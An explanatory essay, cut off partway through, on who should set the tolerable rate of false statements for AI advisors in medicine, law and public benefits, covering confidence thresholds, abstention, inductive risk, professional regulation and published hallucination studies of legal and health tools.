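# Who should set the tolerable rate of false statements for AI advisors in medicine, law and public benefits

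## What an error rate measures and why someone must choose the limit

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers people use to make decisions about their health, legal position or benefits, either directly or through a professional such as a doctor, lawyer or caseworker. Most current advisors run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent answers to questions. Around 40 million US adults a day use OpenAI's chatbot for health advice, according to company figures quoted in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Some US states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). AI advisors give some false answers. The tolerable error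 rate is the highest share of wrong answers at which people may still use a system for a stated task. There is no agreement on whether it should be set by the professions, public authorities, the market and the courts, or the people who act on the answers.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who used ChatGPT to evaluate their symptoms. The patient relied on its wrong diagnosis, and treatment came significantly late. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply and can be a warning sign of a stroke.

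The other two cases come from tests by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, which put computer-generated citizens' questions to a range of language models and compared the answers with gov.uk, the British government's website. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent must have a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly restricted Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died. It also wrongly excluded anyone who already receives other benefits for the child.

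The patient in the first case bore the risk of a stroke. A parent who followed the legal answer would pay for a needless application and live with the stress of it. A carer who believed the benefits answer would probably not claim the allowance, and might never find out that the answer was wrong, since nothing happens when a person fails to apply for money they were owed. In all three cases the harm falls first on the person who asked. The developer of the model may never hear of it, and the government saves money when the allowance goes unclaimed.

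### Missed cases and false alarms

A false negative is a missed case, where the patient has the disease or the claimant qualifies but the system's answer is no. A false positive is a report of a case that does not exist. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out.

Both kinds of error can be common in one system. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on 60 invented patient scenarios. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the tool's first independent safety evaluation. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, Digital Health reports. It also sent roughly 65% of the non-urgent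 cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). These figures depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the study's lead author, said the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and struggled where the danger was less obvious, so a test with more textbook cases would have produced a lower error rate on emergencies.

An AI advisor can easily avoid either missed cases or false alarms if it is allowed unlimited errors of the other kind. Rasmus Arvidsson, a Swedish general practitioner and co-author of a survey on acceptable accuracy for medical AI, says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI that calls everyone sick never misses a serious disease but is useless. The opposite extreme shows more clearly why a single error rate is inadequate. If 10,000 people consult an advisor about chest pain and 100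 of them are having an emergency, an advisor with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 5 emergencies and raises 990 false alarms, for an error rate of about 10%. A program that tells everyone to stay at home misses all 100 emergencies but raises no false alarms, so its error rate is only 1%.

Most systems that sort cases give each case a score and then apply a cut-off, which sets the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *Measuring the accuracy of AI for healthcare?*, Wood discusses a model that reads mammograms. A cut-off of 50% gives equal weight to a missed tumour and a false alarm, but Wood prefers perhaps 25% because missing a tumour is worse. At a 25% chance of cancer, referral and discharge are equally good only if one missed tumour counts as much as three false alarms, and that ratio cannot be derived from the mammograms.

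### Falsehood, confidence and silence

Advisors that write prose can also hallucinate. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Some statements meet only one of these criteria: a lucky guess is true but unsupported, and a sentence copied from an out-of-date leaflet is false but has a source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, and note that others use it for statements not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. Grading methods also affect the rate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that a program that matches answers against a list will mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is not on the list. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the definition used to measure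 it.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If an advisor is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, just as it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a system that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it attaches 0% confidence to every answer. Calibration provides a usable signal of when to stop answering.

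An AI advisor abstains when it declines to answer or passes the question to a human. Because a system can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, demanding "no falsehoods at all" is less helpful than it sounds. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues show that a model in its first stage of training, when it only learns to predict text, will produce errors even if every sentence it learned from was true, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They add that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. That system would meet the demand for zero falsehoods, but it would leave nearly every question from a patient or claimant unanswered.

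### One system, several error rates

Even with the definitions settled, the same system has several error rates, depending on what one counts. Suppose an advisor has an error rate of 1% per statement. If a typical answer contains 20 statements and errors are independent, the chance that an answer has no errors is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 82%, so the error rate per answer is 18%. A person who asks ten such questions during an illness or a benefits claim has an 87% chance of receiving at least one false statement. Real errors cluster, because a system that misunderstands a rule will repeat the mistake, so the true rates per answer and per person would be lower. All three rates would accurately describe the same system, but a vendor and a patients' group would likely quote different ones.

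Counting false statements also misses errors in how an answer's statements fit together. In the Mount Sinai study, as Digital Health Insights describes it, ChatGPT Health correctly explained the danger in a case of early respiratory failure, then advised the patient to wait. Most of its sentences were true, but following the advice could have killed someone. The count misses omissions too. One model in the Open Data Institute's tests gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without first asking about its legal form, which determines what return is due and when.

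An error rate can also be weighted by severity. Suppose one benefits advisor makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, all about office opening hours, and another makes 5, four about opening hours and one about the deadline for an appeal. If a wrong appeal deadline does as much harm as a hundred wrong opening hours, the first advisor scores 20 and the second 104. A severity-weighted rate is probably the one most people would want to know, but it is also the hardest to state neutrally, because someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another.

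An average error rate can hide who gets the errors. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An advisor with that fault might have an excellent national average and still be systematically wrong in Scotland. Full Fact also asked the models the same questions every day for ten weeks, because answers change with the day and the wording. A single round of tests gives only one sample from a distribution that changes over time. The Open Data Institute reported a related problem with the models it tested, which were generally accurate but had a long tail of badly wrong answers.

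### The confidence threshold

If an advisor can abstain, the question of how much error to tolerate turns into a question about when it should speak. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost *c*, and let silence be worth 0. An advisor that is right with probability *p* earns on average *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) by answering. That is more than zero exactly when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. The system should abstain when its estimated chance of being right is below *t*. Solving for *c* gives *c* = *t* / (1 − *t*), the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. A threshold of 0.5 means that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The harm is 3 times the benefit at a threshold of 0.75, 9 times at 0.9, and 99 times at 0.99.

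Error penalties of this kind are old. Kalai and colleagues credit the engineer C. K. Chow's work of 1970, and several national examinations have deducted marks for wrong answers. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues objected that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which makes guessing the best policy however weak the guess. They proposed stating the threshold as an explicit confidence target in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. (The paper prints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 article uses.)

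Two results in the 2026 article show how much a model's score depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time, wrong 76.8% of the time, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Although o4-mini is more accurate, the formula gives it the higher score only when *c* is less than about 1/12. When *c* is 1, both models score below zero, and a user would do better with a model that never answered.

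An invented example with a calibrated advisor shows the choice more clearly, because it rules out bad calibration. The advisor receives 1,000 questions. It is 98% confident in its answers to 600, 85% confident in its answers to 250, and 60% confident in its answers to the remaining 150.

| Threshold | Implied cost of an error | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers withheld |
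|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 600 | 12 | 2% | about 300 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 850 | about 50 | 6% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | about 110 | 11% | 0 |

The threshold sets the minimum confidence for each answer, but the resulting error rate also depends on the mix of questions. A threshold of 0.9 gives 2% errors here, but could give nearly 10% with harder questions. An advisor can therefore meet a rule that fixes the threshold while breaking one that fixes the error rate, or vice versa.

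In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 adds about 212 right answers and 38 wrong ones, or between five and six right answers for each wrong one. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 90 right and 60 wrong, or one and a half for each. Someone who thinks a wrong answer about, say, an eviction notice does as much harm as ten right ones do good will stay at 0.9, with 600 answers. Someone who puts the ratio at three will lower the threshold to 0.75, with 850 answers, and stop there. The two can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about where to stop, so further testing would not settle the question.

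The formula also assumes that silence does neither good nor harm. But silence harms a person with chest pain and no doctor within reach. If that harm is *s*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*) / (1 + *c*). When *c*, the harm from an error, is 9, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8 if *s* is 1, and to 0.5 if *s* is 4. So whoever sets the limit must have a view about what happens to people the advisor turns away, and that varies a good deal between clients who can phone a solicitor and clients who can't afford one.

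The penalty can make abstaining score better than guessing, but as Terven and colleagues note, it does not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. They trained a separate component to decide which of a fixed model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, it raised coverage, the share of questions answered, from 20% to 31% and cut the errors among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set, which it had not trained on, the component scored worse than it would have by never releasing an answer. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues reports a similar problem in four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the penalty stated at 3 or at 9, all four answered too often and ended with negative scores.

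Newer work has made it easier to train models to follow a threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever target the user writes into the prompt. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, which He and colleagues attribute to a routine rescaling step in training that removed the difference between large and small penalties. Without that step, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a small model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. A larger model came much closer, with accuracy an average of 0.1 percentage points below the target when all the test questions were pooled. On one benchmark of obscure facts, however, its average shortfall was 37 points. A pooled figure can therefore hide a large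 shortfall on one kind of question, and questions about the detailed rules of a benefit are perhaps more like obscure facts than like school mathematics.

Engineers are learning to build advisors that keep to a threshold, but this work doesn't determine what the threshold should be. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect real-world harm, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For grading models, they said, the chosen values may be somewhat arbitrary or even random. That is reasonable in a benchmark but would be odd in a clinic. In a later article, they observed that users rarely state a threshold, and that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

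An advisor has a threshold whether or not anyone has written one down. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could decline to answer but had no instruction about how sure it had to be to answer. It became more likely to abstain than to answer once its estimated confidence fell below 77%. By the formula, it behaved as if a wrong answer did about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

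### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated the same problem for hypotheses, rather than answers, since the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that evidence never completely verifies an empirical hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We rightly ask for more evidence about the drug, for ethical reasons. Since accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as scientists. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting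 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes false positives more likely, and discounting them makes false negatives more likely, so researchers make value judgements before they have a result to accept. Measuring an AI advisor's error rate requires similar judgements. Somebody has to decide whether an answer that is right about the rule but vague about the exception counts as an error, and the transcript alone can't settle that. If Douglas is right, as this example suggests, whoever measures the error rate has already made part of the choice of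 limit that the measurement was supposed to inform.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and report them, not to accept hypotheses. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. Those who face each decision can combine the reported probability with their own values. Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He held that reporting a probability of 0.85 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.85, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of belief amounts to accepting a further hypothesis, and philosophers still disagree about this.

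Under Jeffrey's division of labour, an AI advisor would give an answer such as "there is an 85% chance that you qualify" and leave the rest to the claimant. This seems about right when the advisor reports to a caseworker or a doctor, who can weigh a calibrated probability against what they know of the case. It fits much less well when the advisor speaks directly to the person who will act. An answer of 20 statements would be unreadable if each came with a probability. Someone must still decide which possibilities are likely enough to mention, and leaving out a 3% chance of a stroke already treats it as negligible. Some users also ignore low-confidence warnings, as Kalai and colleagues remark in their 2026 article, and treat a hedged answer as they would a plain one.

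A scientist can decline to accept a hypothesis and change nothing, at least for the moment, but an AI advisor in the middle of a conversation has no neutral option. If a man asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday, a confident answer, a percentage, a referral and a refusal would each influence what he does. Jeffrey's reply can shift part of the choice to the user, but the advisor's designer still chooses when it answers and in what form.

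A standard can obscure the choice of limit by using a word instead of a number. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) accepts that perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice and proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that current systems should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". An advantage of this standard is that it applies to the statement itself, so nobody has to trace the harm or establish what the machine believed. It can also become stricter as systems improve. But someone still has to decide what counts as "unacceptably" likely, just as someone had to choose *t* in the formula.

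### Three ways of settling acceptable risk

Researchers studying hazardous technology asked how a society might set such a value long before chatbots existed. In *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) treated the question as a choice among options. They argued that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, because people accept an option with its risks and benefits, in light of the alternatives. The same risk may therefore be worth taking in some circumstances and foolish in others. They sorted the existing methods for making such choices into three types.

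Under professional judgment, the experts who know a technology best decide what is safe enough, either case by case or through codes of practice. For AI advisors, these would be doctors, lawyers and welfare specialists, perhaps with the engineers. Experts know things that no formula includes, such as which mistakes a colleague will catch later. But knowing how often a drug interaction kills does not give them special authority to decide how many refused answers are acceptable to prevent one death.

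A second method, which Fischhoff and colleagues call bootstrapping, uses the risks people already tolerate to set limits for new ones. If patients tolerate a certain rate of missed diagnoses from general practitioners, that rate becomes the limit for an AI advisor. The method is appealing because it relies on a tradeoff that society has already made. But it also assumes that the tradeoff was a good one, when it may reflect only habit, or the fact that people harmed by the errors had no way to object.

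Formal analysis breaks the decision into parts, puts a number on each and computes the best option, as cost-benefit analysis does. The threshold formula is a very small piece of such an analysis. Formal analysis makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them, but a computed answer can look more objective than its inputs. An analyst who values a wrongly discouraged claim for Guardian's Allowance at the weekly payment will get a lower *c* than one who also counts what the money would have meant to a bereaved child. The higher *c* produces an advisor that withholds answers more often. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no method of choosing among risky options, including formal analysis, is free of values.

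## The case for letting the professions decide

People who want the professions to set the limit point out that doctors and lawyers already decide how careful their own work must be. Practitioners see the consequences of mistakes, which engineers and legislators usually don't. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) applied this knowledge to legal research tools. Dahn manages products at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, and so has an interest in the matter, but many lawyers would probably sort errors in a similar way. A right answer with a wrong footnote does little harm, because a lawyer who looks up the case will notice. A long answer that contradicts itself in one paragraph is also fairly safe, because a reader who sees the contradiction will check the sources. An answer that is wrong throughout is more dangerous, because nothing in it reveals the error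 and reading the cited cases does not always expose it.

Professionals also answer for their mistakes. A solicitor in England who gives bad advice can face a negligence claim, must carry insurance to cover such claims, and can lose the right to practise, a sanction that chatbot developers don't face. In *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, Rose (2026) reported that a disciplinary tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations when defending a case before it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, holds its members accountable for what they do with AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

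Professional bodies can also change their guidance without waiting for a legislature. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, issued its Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024, about twenty months after the release of ChatGPT. It could move quickly partly because the opinion does not bind lawyers, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), whose rules bind solicitors in England and Wales, took until August 2026 to issue a warning notice on the misuse of AI. The headline of Cox (2026), *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*, reflects the reactions it gathered from lawyers who specialise in AI.

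### Setting a tolerance without naming a number

The ABA's ethics committee based Opinion 512 on duties that lawyers already had. A lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without enough independent checking may breach the duty of competence, and how much is enough depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. A tool built for legal work, or one that only generates ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience of it. Before submitting anything to a court, the lawyer must review it, including the citations, and correct any errors.

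This rule works rather like a confidence threshold, except that the lawyer checks answers instead of the AI withholding them. The more harm a wrong answer would do, the more the lawyer must check before using it. The committee named no error rate, but a lawyer who decides how many contracts to test is in effect choosing one. If the lawyer checks a random sample of summaries and finds no mistakes, it takes 59 summaries to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. A lawyer who stops at 59 has accepted that the true rate might be nearly 5%, probably without thinking of it that way.

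Other professional bodies have also issued guidance, some of it before the ABA. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* lists guidance from California, Florida, Kentucky, Michigan, Missouri, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Law Society of Northern Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence* tells solicitors to keep effective quality controls over what AI produces, and not to use it where they reasonably believe it would interfere with their duties. The SRA's notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) applies to all firms and individuals the SRA regulates. Today's Conveyancer quotes the regulator as saying that these firms and individuals remain responsible for their work and advice whether or not they used AI. The notice also draws on a 2026 decision in which an immigration tribunal criticised the use of AI in preparing cases.

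None of this specifies how many errors are too many for a solicitor. A regulator that works this way learns about errors mainly when somebody complains. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Nobody can calculate an error rate from those reports without knowing how much work solicitors did with AI that year. The SRA focuses instead on control. According to Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), using AI makes a firm more likely to have to prove that it controlled the tools behind its work.

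The SRA had to be more specific when Garfield.Law applied to become an AI-only law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA examined it for eight months before announcing its approval, which the law firm Dechert dates to 6 May 2025. The Law Society Gazette reports that the SRA set several conditions, including that Garfield may not propose case law, where the risk of hallucination is high, or take any step without the client's approval. Under the SRA's general rules, named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs, and the firm must have insurance.

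The ban on case law amounts to a confidence threshold of 1 for one kind of statement, because Garfield must withhold it at any level of confidence. A plumber approving a draft letter can see whether it gives the right customer and the right sum, but probably can't tell whether it gets the law right, so the solicitors have to check that. At the launch Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded Garfield, was reading the documents from live claims, and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Some letters will then go out without a solicitor reading them, and Young, like the lawyer with the contracts, will need to decide how many faulty ones are tolerable, a figure the SRA's announcement did not give.

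### Legal research tools in 2024

If the amount of checking should depend on the tool, lawyers need to know how often each tool is wrong. In 2023 and 2024 they had to rely mostly on vendors' claims. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a Stanford-led study, tested such claims with 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The tools retrieve documents from a legal database, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main points.

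| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, with incomplete answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, tied for the lowest hallucination rate, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to be wrong. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

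Some of the errors would have been obvious to any lawyer. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. Others were harder to spot. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) argues that a real case cited for something it doesn't support may be more harmful than an invented one, whereas Dahn put wrong references among the least harmful errors. Both judgements come from people who know legal research well, and they seem to disagree because they have different expectations about whether anyone will open the case. Magesh and colleagues also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had nothing to look up.

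The vendors disputed the results. The researchers had first tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. A company spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that this was the wrong tool for the job, but the company had refused three requests for access to the right one. It granted access after the first results came out, and that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, showed about 90% accuracy, and that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one.

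In Legal IT Insider's *Real world reflections on Gen AI hallucination and risk*, Kerry Westland, a partner at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, made the same complaint about the questions. But only 22 of the 202 questions were of the most artificial kind, those built on a false premise, and the tools did best on those. Hallucinations remained common on ordinary research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The vendors' statements did not include the questions or graded answers behind their own figures, so a lawyer could not compare the two sets of tests.

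Products have changed too much since the spring of 2024 for these percentages to describe current tools, but the study still bears on how a profession might set a limit. Two months after the first results, the ABA's committee suggested that tools designed for legal work may need less checking. They do need less than GPT-4, but one of them failed on a third of the questions, so a lawyer who checked it less carefully because it was designed for legal work would have been making a mistake. The study also shows that experts can disagree about what counts as an error. A further grader marked 48 of the answers from written instructions and matched the original label 85% of the time. The disagreement, roughly one answer in seven, is not much less than the hallucination rate of the best tools.

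### Deriving a number for nurses

A profession that wanted a number could start from the share of final decisions it is prepared to see go wrong, and work back to how accurate the AI must be. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a model that does this. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *R* the share of cases in which the nurse follows its advice. The simplest version of the model assumes that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right, so a mistake happens only when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it:

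error = *R* × (1 − *A*).

Reliance rises a little with the AI's accuracy and with the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice on a highly complex task, Tajima's coefficients give *R* = 0.671 + 0.301*A*. An AI with an accuracy of 0.894 would have its advice followed about 94% of the time, and 0.94 × 0.106 is just under 0.10. To keep errors below 10%, then, the AI must be right about 89% of the time. Other nurses and other targets give other requirements:

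| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, complex task | 0.949 | 0.894 | 0.779 |
| Novice, simple task | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.670 |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 0.942 | 0.879 | 0.740 |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 0.909 | 0.806 | 0.539 |

A profession's knowledge of its own members would be most useful when the target is loose, because the required accuracy then depends heavily on who uses the system and for what. A strict target requires high accuracy for everyone.

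Tajima warns that the figures are illustrative, not standards for nursing. The data on reliance come from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online, none of them as nurses, used an AI to predict whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Those data don't cover experience or differences in task difficulty, so Tajima chose the coefficients for both on theoretical grounds. Some clinical evidence supports the direction of the effect of experience. Tajima cites a study of 223 doctors and nurses assessing wounds, in which correct AI advice raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold, wrong advice lowered accuracy, and people with longer experience did better. The size of the table's gap between novice and veteran is still an assumption.

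The assumption that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI matters less for novices, because in the model they seldom overrule it. If novices' own judgement is right only 60% of the time, the AI's required accuracy rises from 0.894 to 0.917. The assumption matters much more for experienced nurses on simple tasks, because they overrule the AI often. If they are right no more than 70% of the time on their own, even a perfect AI could not bring errors below 10%, and a limit on the AI alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. But if nurses are especially good at catching wrong advice, the AI can be considerably less accurate than the table indicates.

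The 10% target is an input to the model. Tajima took it from a range of targets running from lenient to strict, and says that the right one depends on the setting, the severity of the harm and the amount of supervision. A profession might base its target on surveys of what clinicians will accept, but patients may want something else.

### Self-interest and the cost of checking

Professions also have a financial interest in where the limit is set. A strict limit on AI advisors protects the income of the people they might replace, and the body that sets it can sincerely describe it as protecting the public. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice on someone's particular case, so a lawyers' organisation that helps define legal advice also helps define its members' market. Doctors face the same suspicion when a medical board and a state office disagree about an AI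 system, as happened with a prescription pilot in Utah.

Garfield is the legal profession's best reply. When the SRA approved it, Paul Philip, then the chief executive, said that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that could benefit the public, given how many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help. Opinion 512 also limits lawyers' income in one respect, since a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time actually spent, even if the work would have taken longer without AI.

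These replies address only part of the charge. Lawyers mostly avoid small debt claims because their fees would use up the money recovered. Young got the idea of handling these claims from a brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote such debts off, and expects clients with larger claims to want human lawyers. Approving Garfield therefore cost existing firms very little. Its team of about 15 also included four solicitors and a barrister. A firm that competed for profitable work would be a harder test of the profession's openness. Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026 with SRA approval and offers fixed-price litigation, may come closer, although Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) describes it as "human first". The SRA regulates solicitors but does not represent them, so its willingness to admit competitors is weak evidence of what solicitors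 would do if they decided for themselves.

Even if errors fell to 1%, Dahn wrote, lawyers would still have to check every answer. Under such a rule, a more accurate tool would save only slightly more time than a less accurate one. If a tool saves an hour of research and checking its answer takes 40 minutes, the lawyer gains 20 minutes whether the tool is wrong once in six answers or once in a hundred, apart from the time it takes to fix the wrong ones. Stanford HAI made a similar point about the 2024 tools, citing the law firm Paul Weiss, which tested one product for nearly a year and a half without arriving at firm measures of its benefit because checking the output took so much work.

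Dahn replies that lawyers would have to read the cases anyway, and that a tool that finds the right ones sooner, or turns up an issue the lawyer had missed, is useful even if nobody trusts its answer. Before the launch, Thomson Reuters asked lawyers whether it should wait until the tool was perfect, and most wanted it immediately. Dahn's argument is plausible for legal research, though it comes from a company that also sells the database lawyers use to check the answers. The argument is weaker for tasks where checking means doing the whole job again, such as summarising a long contract.

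The ABA's sliding scale can let lawyers save more time by checking fewer answers, but more errors get through. Suppose the lawyer in the example has a tool with a 1% error rate and checks only one answer in ten. The average time saved per answer rises from 20 minutes to 56. Over 1,000 answers, that saves another 600 hours but lets through about nine wrong answers that full checking would have caught, or one for every 67 extra hours saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the nine answers were about and whether clients share in the savings. Lawyers can judge the first better than anyone else, but their interests may differ from their clients' on the second.

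### People with no professional to check for them

All these rules assume that a professional stands between the AI and the person who acts on its advice, but often there isn't one. The SRA's warning notice covers a solicitor who asks ChatGPT about an eviction, but not a tenant who asks it the same question. A November 2026 item from Stanford HAI reports that research by Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. Law firms presumably drafted some of those, but people without lawyers can now draft lawsuits with AI too, and no professional rule requires them to check the citations.

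People without legal training are also less able to check an AI advisor's answers. Dahn's reassurance about wrong footnotes and contradictory paragraphs depends on the reader noticing them and checking the sources. For a tenant who does neither, all of Dahn's categories of error may be equally dangerous. Magesh and colleagues were particularly concerned about tools that accept a user's mistaken premise, because people who represent themselves are more likely to start from one. A limit on false statements that is safe for lawyers can therefore be much too loose for other users.

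The professions can reply that this is a reason to extend their reach. Garfield is an example of how they could. A business owner without a lawyer uses the system directly, and named solicitors are responsible for what it produces. But Garfield came under the SRA's rules because its founders applied to be a law firm. A company that offers a general chatbot without presenting it as a legal service has little reason to apply. Doctors and lawyers could still write the test questions for such a chatbot, grade its answers and say which errors are intolerable, but they have no power to make its developer submit it for testing, or to withdraw it if it fails.

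## The case for a limit set by public authorities

Governments, unlike professional bodies, can forbid a company to offer an AI advisor until the advisor passes a test, and can make the company withdraw it if it later fails one. People who want public authorities to set the tolerable error rate think that these authorities also have the best claim to do so. A stricter limit means fewer wrong answers but more withheld ones, and most of the people harmed by either are strangers to whoever sets the limit. Supporters argue that a doctor's opinion about what we owe to strangers counts for no more than anyone else's, so in a democracy a body that answers to voters should decide openly and give its reasons.

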